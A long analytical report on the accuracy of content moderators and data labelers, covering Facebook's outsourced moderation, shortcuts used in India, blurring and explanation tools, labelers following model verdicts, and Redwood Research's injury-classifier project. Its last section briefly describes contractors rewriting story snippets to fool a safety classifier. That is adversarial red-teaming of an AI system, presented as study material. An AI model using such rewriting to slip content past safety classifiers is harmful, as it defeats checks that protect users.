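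Randomizing the order of tasks can remove much of that doubt. If a platform shuffles its queue, some raters will happen to compare two answers just after reading several accounts of abuse, and others will compare the same two after reading several recipes. The developer could then check whether judgments differ between the two situations. Detecting a drop from 60% to 55% in how often raters prefer the safe answer would take about 1,500 independent judgments in each situation, which is feasible for a large project.

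That would capture effects lasting minutes but miss the numbness that Murmu developed over months. To measure slower effects, a firm that already rotates people off disturbing material could randomize when each person leaves, without exposing anyone for longer than its existing limit. Those who had left and those still waiting would then label the same new set of borderline items, and a panel with ample time and no recent exposure would supply the reference answers. Blurring images may protect people during such work, but moderators say that it makes accurate decisions harder (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*), so both groups would need to see the test items in the same form.

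## Outsourced social media moderators in the United States and India

Moderators at outsourcing firms often face a time limit, an accuracy target, disturbing material and an insecure contract all at once, so it is hard to tell which condition caused a particular mistake. But moderators can sometimes explain how a mistake happened, and researchers in India watched some of them make decisions on screen.

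### Facebook's accuracy score

By 2019, Facebook (now Meta) had about 15,000 moderators, most of them employed by outsourcing firms. For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of one such firm, Cognizant. About 1,000 moderators worked at its site in Phoenix, Arizona, for $15 an hour.

A Phoenix moderator made about 1,500 decisions a week. Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of them for an audit, in which another Cognizant employee checked whether each decision was right. Full-time Facebook employees then reviewed some of the auditor's decisions, and the moderator's accuracy score was based on the results.

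The accuracy target in Phoenix was 95%, and moderators who fell below it risked losing their jobs. The site as a whole usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a New York University report, gives 98% as Facebook's general goal. According to Packt Hub, Cognizant's contract set the same target for its site in Tampa, Florida. Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reports that the 800 moderators there regularly missed it.

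Tampa's score of 92 counts acceptable posts that moderators rightly left up, although WCVU's *Report Facebook Has Issues With a Moderation Site in Tampa Florida* (2019) describes it as the share of bad content that the site filtered out. If 10% of the audited posts broke the rules, a score of 92 could mean that moderators missed anywhere from none of the violations, if every error was a false alarm, to 80% of them, if every error was a miss.

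Small samples also make an individual's score unreliable. With 55 audited decisions, a moderator could make only two errors and still meet the target, because a third would lower the score to 94.5%. If the firm scored each week separately, a moderator who agreed with auditors 97% of the time in the long run would miss the target in about 23% of weeks, while one who agreed 92% of the time would meet it in about 17%.

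### Guessing the auditor's answer

A moderator Newton calls Miguel said, "Accuracy is only judged by agreement." If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, his decision counted as correct. Like kappa, the score does not detect errors that both people make.

Moderators also had to give the same reason as the auditor, so they lost the point if they correctly removed a post but chose the wrong rule. If 30% of posts deserve removal, a moderator who makes the right decision to remove or keep a post 96% of the time but names the wrong rule for one in ten correct removals would score about 93%, below the target.

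This gives moderators a reason to leave doubtful posts up, because a post that stays up needs no rule. Let p be the chance that the auditor would remove a post, and q the chance that an auditor who removed it would choose the same rule as the moderator. Removing the post earns the point with probability pq, and leaving it up earns the point with probability 1 − p. Removal is the better bet only if:

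p > 1/(1 + q)

A moderator who expects to match the auditor's rule half the time should therefore remove a post only if the auditor is more than 67% likely to do so. This higher threshold would lead to more misses. Newton doesn't report whether moderators reasoned this way, so this is a prediction from the scoring rule.

Moderators and auditors sometimes disagreed about how much evidence a decision required. Christopher Gray, who moderated Facebook posts in Dublin for the outsourcing firm CPL, told Barrett about a picture of a baby with closed eyes, limp arms and an adult's foot on its chest. Gray thought it showed a violent death and deleted it. The auditor saw too little evidence that the baby was dead, so the deletion counted as an error and the picture went back up. Gray and another CPL moderator said they were told they had lost their jobs because their accuracy had fallen to about 95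 percent.

Moderators could appeal the errors auditors marked, which they called getting the point back. Clifford Jeudy, who worked in Tampa, estimates that he got two-thirds of his errors overturned. At that rate, appeals would raise a score of 94 to 98. Appeals could only raise a score, because nobody appeals when an auditor wrongly agrees with them. A moderator's final score therefore depended partly on how willing they were to argue.

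Some disputes turned violent. A former Tampa moderator described the loud arguments and occasional fistfight as very distracting. In Phoenix, an auditor told Newton that moderators had tried to intimidate him in the parking lot five or six times in a year, and that he began bringing a gun to work. A threatened auditor might return a point that the moderator didn't deserve.

### Confusing rules and other causes of error

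Phoenix moderators also struggled to find the current rules. Facebook changed its policy every other Wednesday and sent out further guidance almost daily, often through an internal social network that showed posts out of order. Six current and former employees said they had made wrong decisions because an outdated post appeared at the top of the feed. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, managers told moderators to remove a video, then a few hours later to leave it up. Such errors are systematic because everyone who reads the same outdated instruction is likely to make the same mistake.

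Cognizant sometimes made up its own rules. Facebook's standards did not explicitly prohibit erotic asphyxiation, so a team leader decided to allow images of choking unless the fingers pressed into the person's skin. If Cognizant's auditors applied the same rule, they would have found nothing wrong.

Time pressure may have mattered less in Phoenix than unclear rules. Miguel spent less than 30 seconds on each post and judged up to 400 a day, so judging took him less than 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. He had no fixed quota, but managers asked for an explanation if his daily count fell into the 200s. Asking a more experienced colleague about a rule took time, so pressure to keep up his count could still have discouraged him from checking.

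The material may have changed some moderators' beliefs as well as their mental health. Several told Newton that conspiracy theories spread among their colleagues, some of whom began to doubt that the Parkland school shooting had happened as reported. Moderators who believe a false claim may leave it up even if they are not tired or desensitized, but Newton doesn't describe any decisions that changed for this reason.

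Other moderators said they paid little attention to the work. At an Accenture site in Austin, Texas, many listened to music or streamed movies while moderating, according to Bloomberg News interviews that Barrett cites. A former moderator in Phoenix said he used marijuana on the job almost every day. Either habit could cause both misses and false alarms, though nobody compared these moderators' decisions with their colleagues'.

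### The estimate of 300,000 wrong decisions a day

Barrett's report is the source of a widely quoted estimate that Facebook's moderators made 300,000 mistakes a day. He took the error rate from *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (Zuckerberg, 2018), in which Facebook's chief executive conceded that moderators "make the wrong call in more than one out of every 10 cases." Users and automated systems reported over three million items a day, and 10% of three million is 300,000.

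The assumed workload is plausible. Three million items a day divided among 15,000 moderators is 200 each, or 280 if each moderator works five days a week. That is close to the 300 a day in Phoenix.

The estimate of 300,000 is rough, and the true number could be higher or lower. Barrett assumes that a person reviewed every reported item, but software may have handled some of them. He also applies an error rate from 2018 to the daily number of reported items given in his 2020 report. Zuckerberg said the error rate was "more than" 10%, so 10% is a minimum.

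The estimate also does not separate misses from false alarms or show what caused them. Zuckerberg had acknowledged in 2017 that moderators made both kinds of error with hate speech in political debates. Moderators would probably have made some of these mistakes even with unlimited time, because the rules were hard to apply.

The investigative news organization ProPublica found a higher error rate in 2017, when it asked Facebook to explain 49 decisions that readers had questioned, mostly decisions to leave up apparent hate speech. Facebook admitted that 22 of them (45%) were mistakes. But this rate is even less representative of moderation in general, because readers submit the decisions that look wrong to them.

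### Facebook's replies and Meta's later figures

Facebook disputed much of what moderators said about their work. After Newton told the company about his interviews, it invited him to visit the Phoenix site. A spokeswoman who met him there said the moderators' stories did not reflect the daily experience of most contractors in Phoenix or elsewhere. Five employees who had volunteered to speak said they felt safe and supported, but the man who ran the site sat in on the interviews.

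Facebook told Barrett its contractors did not enforce quotas and encouraged moderators to take as much time as they needed. Arun Chandra, the vice president in charge of outsourced moderation, said the contractors managed the daily work and Facebook investigated any problem it heard about. He also said negative reports didn't match what he had seen on site visits. Facebook refused to let Barrett visit a site, so he relied on former moderators. Some of them were suing the company or considering it, which gave them a reason to stress its failings.

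Cognizant said that it investigated all threats of violence thoroughly. It announced in October 2019 that it would leave content moderation.

Meta was still acknowledging errors in December 2024, when its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, told reporters that error rates were "still too high" and that the company took down harmless content too often, according to Slashdot's *Meta Says It's Mistakenly Moderating Too Much*. He was mainly describing wrongful removals, whereas ProPublica's readers had mostly found posts that were wrongly left up.

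Meta's claim that its AI models make 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers is relative, so if reviewers were still wrong 10 percent of the time, the models would be wrong 8.7 percent of the time. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What is content moderation?* (2024) cites an earlier statement by Meta that it had about 15,000 moderators. A short search found no newer number, and there may be far fewer moderators now that language models handle about half of the review requests that used to go to people.

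### Shortcuts among moderators in India

The moderators in Phoenix and Dublin mostly described their work from memory. But for *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India and used screen sharing to watch some of them work. A quota of about 1,500 items a shift left these moderators 19 seconds for each. They were also expected to be at least 95% accurate, which still allowed about 75 errors a shift.

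*Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed*, by Chatterjee and colleagues, describes several shortcuts that moderators took. One woman who moderated audio for an Indian social media platform could end a live stream or remove a post in two steps, but needed four to reduce a post's visibility. To save time, she skipped items marked for reduced visibility. Some of them, such as accounts impersonating other people, stayed up until another moderator dealt with them.

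Moderators may not have time for the extra steps at this pace. If each step takes five seconds, reducing a post's visibility takes 20 seconds, which is more than the average time available for the whole item, even before the moderator has listened to anything. Skipping an item may also protect the moderator's score if auditors check only completed decisions.

The same difference in steps could also make decisions too harsh. The University of Queensland reports that moderators on some platforms were more likely to remove such posts altogether because removal was quicker. The posts may have broken a rule, but moderators gave them a harsher penalty than the platform intended.

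Another moderator reviewed profiles in which software had highlighted certain words. Chatterjee and colleagues watched her delete the words without considering the context, even though they might have been part of a harmless joke. They attribute this partly to tight deadlines, but her supervisor had also told her to make sure none of the highlighted words remained. More time would not have helped unless the supervisor had also changed that instruction.

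In other cases, moderators could not see the context because the software that sorted posts into queues often separated posts from the surrounding conversation. Without the earlier messages, a moderator can't tell whether a remark is a joke between friends, however long they look at it.

Over time, moderators also reduced long guidelines to a short list of clear violations that they could remember. This probably leads to misses when a post is harmful in a way that isn't on the list. It can also cause false alarms when a rule has exceptions. For example, Facebook prohibited the statement "I hate all men" but began to allow it in January 2019 if the writer had just been through a breakup. A moderator who remembered only the basic rule would wrongly remove such a post.

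The direction of error therefore depended on which action was quickest.

| Shortcut | How it saved time | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping posts marked for reduced visibility | Reducing visibility took four steps | Misses |
| Removing those posts instead | Removal took two steps | Too harsh a penalty |
| Deleting every highlighted word | No need to read the context | False alarms |
| Relying on a short list of violations | No need to check the full guidelines | Misses, and false alarms where rules have exceptions |

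Chatterjee and colleagues found that moderators relied on familiar patterns, personal impressions, knowledge shared with colleagues and ways to save time. In their view, moderators aimed for plausible decisions more than consistent ones. A plausible decision may satisfy an auditor even if another moderator would have decided differently.

The screen-sharing sessions are good evidence that these shortcuts occur, especially since people might be more careful than usual when they know someone is watching. But with 16 participants and no set of correct answers, the study can't show how often shortcuts caused errors. It also doesn't compare moderators with different targets.

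A platform could test the effect of the extra steps by randomly choosing half of its moderators to reduce a post's visibility in two steps while the others still needed four. A separate panel would then check the same kinds of posts from both groups. If the moderators with fewer steps skipped fewer posts, the extra steps had caused some of the misses. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend standardizing the number of steps, giving moderators a rulebook they can search quickly, and creating separate queues for different violations.

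### What outsourcing may add

Quotas and low pay can exist in any company, so they don't show that outsourcing itself makes moderation less accurate. Outsourcing could still affect accuracy if it separates moderators from the people who write the rules. At Facebook, a policy team of over 100 people wrote detailed rules that were supposed to leave moderators little discretion. But according to Newton, Cognizant's managers discouraged employees from raising questions with Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client.

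Valera Zaicev reviewed Facebook content for CPL in Dublin. In his first year, he worked in Facebook's own building and reviewed material from the former Soviet republics, including possible threats and hate speech in several languages. He handled 60 to 80 items a day and could ask Facebook employees who knew the region. He then moved to a CPL building about two miles away, where his target rose to 350 items a day. He told Barrett that his supervisors there didn't know the local slurs or terrorist groups. He said that quality fell, and that moderators under this pressure typically leave up posts that should come down.

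CPL employed Zaicev throughout, so outsourcing alone did not explain the change he described. But his workload increased at the same time as he lost access to experts, and his account doesn't show how much each contributed.

Insecure contracts may also influence decisions. GIZ's *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, describes short contracts, subcontracting that shifts risk onto workers, and software that tracks their errors and output in real time. The labor rights group Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labelers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines. According to IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, some lost pay when they missed targets they considered unrealistic. Workers who can easily lose income have more reason to choose the answer an auditor will accept.

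High turnover means moderators often leave before they have much experience with the rules. Chandra said attrition was low, but Facebook would not give a figure, and Barrett's interviews suggest that moderators rarely stayed more than a year or two. Sometimes the whole workforce changes, and a new team must learn the rules. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that Meta moved its African moderation to Ghana after lawsuits in Kenya. Nobody has published figures on whether the new team had a higher error rate.

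Secrecy makes errors harder to study and may make them harder to avoid. All the employees Newton interviewed had signed agreements not to discuss their work for Facebook. Phoenix moderators could not have pens or paper at their desks, in case they wrote down users' personal information, so they couldn't take notes on the rules. Many platforms treat their internal guidelines as trade secrets, which keeps outside experts from checking whether moderators apply them correctly.

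### Unfamiliar languages and cultures

Outsourcing firms often assign moderators content from places they don't know well. The moderators Chatterjee interviewed in India reviewed posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East. Facebook's moderators used the company's own translation software when they didn't know a language. In 2020, Facebook supported more than 100 languages, and its moderators together understood more than 50. A translation may leave out the tone or local meaning that makes a phrase threatening.

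A lack of moderators who know the language can do far more harm than a few isolated mistakes. During the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar, Facebook had at most a few moderators who spoke Burmese, all working outside the country for contractors. The company later said it had arranged to hire over 100. Better pay or more time would not have given the existing moderators the language skills they lacked.

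But outsourcing can also help a platform find people who speak the right language. Chandra told Barrett that contractors supplied moderators fluent in dozens of languages and could quickly assign more people to a crisis, as they did during unrest in Hong Kong and Iran. Barrett replies that Facebook could directly employ moderators around the world.

The evidence on cultural distance is mixed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Blame Your Indian Content Moderator* repeats an account of Indian moderators who kept removing bikini photos that the guidelines allowed. Its author, who interviewed moderators and managers in India, thinks that companies more often blame culture for problems with their policies. Pixel Envy's *Interviews with Contract Moderators for Facebook Describe PTSD and a Psychologically Debilitating Work Environment* quotes Newton's explanation that Facebook opened sites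 in Phoenix, Austin and Tampa partly to improve accuracy. Phoenix and Tampa still missed their targets, so knowing American culture may have helped the moderators but was not enough.

### In-house and outsourced moderators

In-house moderation can differ from outsourced work. For *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 staff in 2020 at a mid-sized US platform they call FanBase. New moderators there had a 60-day introduction, compared with the eight days of training that Gray described at CPL. They could ask colleagues for a second opinion on difficult posts, and were supposed to get one before deleting a very large chat room. The moderation team also wrote the rules.

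FanBase's moderators handled 500 reports a week. The table compares this with the workloads at the other companies, assuming eight-hour days, five-day weeks and no breaks.

| Workplace | Reported workload | Time available per item |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's building in Dublin | 60 to 80 a day | 6 to 8 minutes |
| FanBase | 500 a week | 4.8 minutes |
| Cognizant in Phoenix | About 1,500 a week | 96 seconds |
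| CPL's building in Dublin (Zaicev) | 350 a day | 82 seconds |
| CPL in Dublin (Gray) | 600 to 800 a day | 36 to 48 seconds |
| Moderators in India | About 1,500 a day | 19 seconds |

The content differed in difficulty. Gray first worked on pornography, which is often quick to recognize, while Zaicev compared threats in several languages. The workloads still differed so much that comparing FanBase with an outsourcing firm would show little about outsourcing alone.

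In-house moderators can make systematic errors too. FanBase's team spent an hour or two discussing how to handle false claims about the 2020 US election without reaching a firm conclusion. One analyst thought that most of the team leaned left and was overcompensating by being too lenient toward right-wing chat rooms. Discussion gave the team a chance to notice a shared bias, but it could also have led everyone to adopt the same mistaken view.

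Roberts and colleagues, Barrett, Newton, and Chatterjee and colleagues do not compare the accuracy of in-house and outsourced moderators. Facebook could have made a partial comparison in March 2020, when moderators went home because of the pandemic and some full-time employees took over posts about suicide, child exploitation and terrorism. Barrett saw this as a possible trial for bringing moderation in-house, but he reports no error rates. Any comparison would also have been limited because the employees reviewed different content under unusual conditions.

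To compare the groups fairly, a platform could give both the same random sample of posts, the same rules and equal time. Independent experts would supply the reference answers, because a score based on Facebook employees' judgments would favor moderators who already think as they do. The platform could then change one condition at a time, for example by letting half of the outsourced moderators ask the policy team questions directly. If that half made fewer errors, distance from the rule writers would be part of the problem, and the platform could reduce it without hiring every moderator itself.

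## Blurring, explanations and breaks tested on labelers

Some researchers have tested three ways to make labeling easier or less distressing: hiding parts of disturbing images, explaining posts to labelers, and interrupting long batches with entertainment. Most recruited crowd workers for one short session, so the few tests with professional moderators deserve extra weight.

### Hiding part of the image

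Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018), in *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, asked how little of an image a labeler needs to see to recognize it as objectionable. They proposed blurring every image and letting labelers sharpen only the parts they needed. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, in which a pixel at distance d gets a weight proportional to:

e^(−d²/(2σ²))

A pixel 14 pixels from the center counts 14% as much as the central one when σ is 7 and 61% as much when σ is 14, so the stronger blur removes much larger details. In 2018, Dang and colleagues tried early designs only on harmless images.

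Das, Dang and Lease ran the main experiment in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020) on Mechanical Turk. Each worker sorted nine images, of which three showed sex or nudity, three showed violence and three were safe. The researchers had removed ambiguous images beforehand. A different group of workers used each of the six interfaces. Workers then answered questions about how they would feel if this were their job.

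| Interface | Accuracy compared with no blur | Workers who would feel emotionally drained |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | −11.5 points | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | −26.9 points | 19% |
| Strong blur with a slider to reduce it | −4.5 points | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to uncover an area for good | −1.6 points | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to uncover an area briefly | +0.4 points | 18% |

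Fixed blur made workers less accurate because they couldn't see what they were judging. Workers were not significantly more or less accurate with the three adjustable versions than with the clear image, and none of the six interfaces significantly changed how long they took. Das and colleagues recommend the hover version, which significantly reduced expected exhaustion. The click version had the worst exhaustion scores, perhaps because uncovering an image click by click is tiring in itself.

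The experiment could have missed a modest loss of accuracy. The exhaustion percentages are consistent with groups of only 30 to 38 people per interface, although the design called for 100 assignments each. If 35 people judged nine images each and were right about 85% of the time, the 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy between two interfaces would be nearly six percentage points. Das and colleagues counted only whether workers chose the right category, so their results don't separate misses from false alarms.

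It is also unclear how much disturbing material the adjustable blur hid. Das and colleagues recorded clicks and mouse movements but don't report how much of each image people uncovered, and someone who hovered over every part of a violent photograph would have seen all of it. The session took about 14 minutes, which is too short to show whether the tool would slow the numbness or distress that moderators develop over months.

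Professional reviewers reacted less well to blurring. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested grayscale and blurring in live review queues at Google. Grayscale improved reviewers' mood, and they still flagged the most violent images effectively, according to Das and colleagues. Blurring irritated them, even though they could hover over an image to see the original. Hovering may annoy a reviewer with hundreds of images, though it hardly bothers someone with nine.

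*Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions* describes an online experiment and two controlled studies of six techniques for video moderation. Two of the techniques, turning the footage into a cartoon and placing positive videos between the others, significantly reduced moderators' negative emotions. But adding one harmless video for each video under review would cut a 10% share of harmful videos to 5%. If moderators treated the additions as part of the queue, the prevalence effect could lead them to miss more violations.

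Text is harder to soften because the harm lies in its meaning. The *HateBuffer* system modifies hate speech before a moderator reads it, partly by concealing which group a post attacks. This should make the post feel less personal to a moderator who belongs to that group. But many policies prohibit an insult to immigrants and allow the same insult to landlords, so a moderator would still need to know whether the hidden group is protected.

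### Explaining subtle posts to crowd workers

A hurried labeler may approve a polite insult because it contains no slur, or flag a harmless post because it contains swearing. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent both errors by showing a short explanation next to each post. The explanation named the targeted group and the implied stereotype if the post was toxic, or gave a reason such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate" if it was harmless.

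The study randomly assigned 454 Mechanical Turk workers to four groups, all of which judged the same 30 posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic and ten only looked toxic. One group saw no explanation, the second saw only the name of the targeted group, the third saw full explanations written by GPT-3.5, and the fourth saw full explanations written by the researchers.

The table covers the 20 difficult posts. Its first column is the accuracy of workers who saw the researchers' explanations, minus the reported gains.

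| | No explanation | GPT-3.5's explanations | Researchers' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic posts flagged | 57% | 56% | 64% |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 28% | 22% | 20% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.77 | 0.92 | 1.21 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Explanations written by the researchers helped labelers tell toxic posts from harmless ones and hardly changed how readily they called a post toxic. GPT-3.5's explanations reduced false alarms but not misses. Zhang and colleagues attribute a 2.4-point gain on subtly toxic posts to GPT-3.5's explanations, but that doesn't fit the other published figures, so the effect on misses was probably small at best.

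Zhang and colleagues wanted to make people think more slowly, and with full explanations the median time per post rose from 10.6 seconds to about 15. But workers who saw only the name of the targeted group also took about four seconds longer and didn't become more accurate, so extra time alone doesn't explain the improvement. More of them also found the task mentally demanding (56%, compared with 41% in each group with full explanations). The researchers' explanations were always right and almost stated the answer, so some workers may have improved by following them rather than by reading more carefully.

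The labelers didn't follow the explanations blindly, since they still missed 36% of the subtly toxic posts. Some may have read the explanation and disagreed that a joke based on a stereotype deserved a warning. Neither more time nor a better explanation of the joke would settle that disagreement, because it would be about the rule.

Wrong explanations misled people. When GPT-3.5 described one implicitly toxic post as harmless, 40% of workers judged the post correctly, compared with 55% of those who saw no explanation. Majority voting would widen the gap. A vote of five workers would judge the post correctly about 60% of the time without the explanation and 31% of the time with it.

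### Explanations for Snapchat moderators

Professional moderators already know the rules, so explanations might help them less. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested this with 25 Snapchat moderators, none of them new hires. Each judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with a structured explanation. A structured explanation marks the relevant words in the post. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, it would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanizing comparison. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions and which set of posts appeared in each.

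Moderators averaged 18.14 seconds a post, and structured explanations made them 1.34 seconds faster, with a 95% margin of about 0.6 seconds either way. Showing them the rule had no effect on speed. In a survey afterward, 80% said they had looked at the rule only when in doubt, and 12% said they had ignored it. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy.

With structured explanations, nine moderators became significantly faster, three became slower and 13 showed no clear change. All three who slowed down had seen structured explanations first, when they were still getting used to unfamiliar posts. The statistical model allowed for differences in moderators' usual speed but not in how they responded to explanations, so the average gain for moderators outside the study is less certain than the margin of error suggests.

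In an eight-hour shift, saving 1.34 seconds a post frees about 35 minutes. An employer could use that time for breaks or for difficult posts. The employer could also raise the quota by about 126 posts, which would expose moderators to more hate speech and give them less time for each post.

Calabrese and colleagues included some wrong explanations to imitate a model's mistakes. In each set of 800 posts, 80 were acceptable but were explained as violations, and another 80 broke the rules for a different reason than the one given. Accuracy didn't change significantly on either group. With 25 moderators, each comparison uses about 2,000 judgments per condition, so a large loss of accuracy is unlikely.

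However, every explanation in this experiment pointed toward a violation. The experiment therefore tested whether explanations could lead moderators to flag harmless posts, but not whether moderators would miss a hateful post if a model called it harmless, as GPT-3.5 had done with the crowd workers. Violations also made up 90% of the posts, so answering "violation" every time would have scored 90%. Without explanations, individual moderators scored between 73% and 92%. Some of their apparent errors may have been mistakes in the reference labels, which came from crowd workers.

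Experience may explain the difference between the two studies, since moderators who know the policy well are better able to notice a bad explanation. Format may matter too, because marked words save reading time while an added sentence increases it. But marked words can also lead moderators to overlook context, as happened with the moderator in India who deleted highlighted words without considering it. Some of the Snapchat moderators said they still had to read the whole post to understand the marked part.

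At 18 seconds a post, each Snapchat moderator spent about 12 hours on the experiment. That is far longer than the crowd workers' sessions, but too short to show whether people stop checking explanations after months of finding them mostly right.

### When labelers follow the model

Model assistance can reduce the average error rate and still make the remaining errors harder to correct. Suppose a labeler working alone misses 20% of harmful items. Now suppose the labeler first sees the verdict of a model that misses 5%, and accepts it half the time without further thought.

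| | Missed by one labeler | Missed by a vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 20% | 5.8% |
| With the model, when it is right | 10% | 0.9% |
| With the model, when it is wrong | 60% | 68% |
| With the model, all harmful items | 12.5% | 4.2% |

Assistance reduces the total number of misses, but about four in five of those that remain after the vote are now items the model also missed. The labels therefore tend to repeat the model's failures, which makes those failures harder to find for a developer who uses the labels to test or retrain it.

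A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but the prevalence effect suggests that labelers would also catch a smaller share of them. There is little direct evidence of how strong this effect is in moderation. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often paid moderators accept a current model's wrong verdict on harmful content, though a short search could have missed one.

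Having labelers record their own decision before they see the model's might limit the damage, because the employer gets an independent judgment and can send disagreements to a second person. This saves less time and leaves labelers' exposure unchanged, because they still read every post in full. Alternatively, the employer could hide the model's verdict on a random 10% of items and compare error rates to see how much labelers follow it.

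### Short breaks and entertainment

Breaks should help most with fatigue and boredom, but the best-known labeling experiments mainly measured whether people kept working. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, gave Mechanical Turk workers queues with at least an hour of work. Some workers periodically got a comic to read, others got a game in which they could gamble part of their earnings at fair odds, and a comparison group got no breaks. Each group had 30 workers on each of three tasks.

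The table compares the number of items completed by workers who had breaks with the number completed by workers who had none. This comparison holds only if the published regression coefficients describe the number of completed items. Asterisks mark significant effects.

| Task | Comic | Gambling game |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 4.6 times as many* | 3.0 times as many* |
| Merging duplicate database entries | 2.8 times as many* | 1.3 times as many |
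| Identifying the subject of an image | 1.5 times as many | Half as many* |

Rzeszotarski and colleagues suggest that breaks work better when the task is demanding and the break resembles it. Simple images are quick to judge, so even a short game may have distracted the labelers. *Chain Reactions*, a study of how to order small tasks, also warns that interruptions can slow people down.

Accuracy and speed improved slightly with breaks, but not significantly. On the same reading of the coefficients, workers without breaks rated only about five articles on average before they left. Many of them can't have worked long enough to tire, so the breaks probably made the work more appealing rather than reversing fatigue. Breaks may also have kept bored workers from quitting, which would lower average accuracy even if each person worked more carefully. An employer of moderators on fixed shifts would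 need to know whether a break improves the next hour's decisions.

Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015), in *And Now for Something Completely Different*, continued this research with what they call micro-diversions. According to the reading notes *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, they asked whether diversions keep people working and improve their performance, or whether switching does more harm than good. The tasks again included rating Wikipedia articles and merging database entries, and the researchers again treated continuing to work as a sign of engagement. None of these tasks involves disturbing material, so the research is more relevant to boredom than to exposure to such material.

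Pleasant breaks may do little for people with long exposure to such material. In *Awe Versus Aww*, over 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented social media posts and saw baby animals or impressive landscapes during breaks. Longer-serving moderators had stronger negative experiences, and the researchers think this accumulated burden canceled most of the breaks' benefit. The researchers did not assign career length, so something else about long-serving moderators could explain the difference.

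Employers could also shorten shifts or rotate people between disturbing and ordinary queues, but no published experiment seems to have tested how either change affects moderators' accuracy. The closest comparison for shift length is the field study of airport screeners, whose detection declined over time when bags arrived quickly. If moderation works the same way, shorter shifts may improve accuracy mainly where moderators can't control the pace.

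## Working conditions in an adversarial training project and in published standards

AI safety researchers depend on paid labelers too. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, used adversarial training to build a classifier meant to block any story sentence describing a new injury. The material was fan fiction, so it was milder than the content in most moderation queues, but the project needed far more reliable labels than most labeling projects do.

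### Who labeled the stories

Redwood hired contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork, the labeling company Surge AI and a Facebook post. More than 100 people labeled snippets, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Judging by the published dataset sizes, these 25 people averaged roughly 19,000 labels each, so one person's habits could affect about 4% of the data.

Each snippet had three sentences of a story and a fourth that continued it. Labelers answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" when asked whether the fourth sentence introduced a new injury or made an earlier one worse than expected. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or cut counted as an injury, including illness and death. A longer document covered unusual cases.

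New labelers had to match Redwood's answers on ten snippets. Someone who gets 5% of snippets wrong would pass only 60% of the time, and someone who gets 20% wrong would pass 11% of the time. The test could catch people who had misunderstood the task, but it couldn't measure a labeler's error rate or show whether their work got worse later. Redwood also audited some of the later labels.

Of the snippets used for training, 89% got only one label. If labelers disagreed, a staff member's answer took priority, and ties went to the more injurious answer. "Unsure" also counted as an injury. Redwood chose these rules to favor false alarms over misses, because the classifier was supposed to be cautious.

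### Agreement on rare injuries

Redwood was more careful with the 100,033 ordinary snippets it used for testing. Two people labeled each one, and a more trusted auditor settled disagreements. The two labels differed on only 391 snippets (0.39%), a kappa of about 0.92.

Injuries were rare, however, so the overall rate could hide a fair number of misses. Only 2,447 snippets ended up with an injury label. Suppose that labelers worked independently, each missed a share m of the injuries, and never raised false alarms. If the auditor always chose correctly, then:

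disagreements / injuries found = 2m/(1 + m)

If all 391 disagreements came from one labeler missing an injury, each labeler would have missed about 9% of injuries, and both would have missed about 19 of the same ones. If only half of the disagreements came from misses, each would have missed about 4%, and both would have missed about four of the same ones. The number missed by both would be higher if some injuries were hard for everyone to notice.

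Each version of the classifier missed only two or three of the 2,447 known injuries, so even a few shared misses matter. An injury that the labelers and the classifier all missed would not appear in that count.

Disagreement was much more common on snippets that contractors had rewritten to fool the classifier. Ziegler and colleagues report 351 disagreements, or 10.2%, which implies about 3,440 snippets. Their final test set of rewritten snippets has only 1,584, so the rate would be 22% if all the disagreements were in that set.

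### How instructions produced borderline examples

Because of a miscommunication between Redwood and its vendor, labelers of the ordinary test snippets could not choose "Unsure". Redwood then removed that option for the rewritten test snippets for consistency, and labelers marked many borderline ones "Yes".

The broad definition of injury affected the main result too. Four ordinary test snippets got past at least one version of the classifier, and the researchers considered only one of them clearly injurious. The final version missed two, both ambiguous. In one, a character tells another that he "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which could mean he had been injured or drunk. Under a narrower definition, the final classifier might have missed none.

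In an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability*, Ziegler says that counting ambiguous cases as injuries made sense for training but made the evaluation too hard. He would have preferred a narrow definition of failure for testing and a wider one for training, to leave a safety margin.

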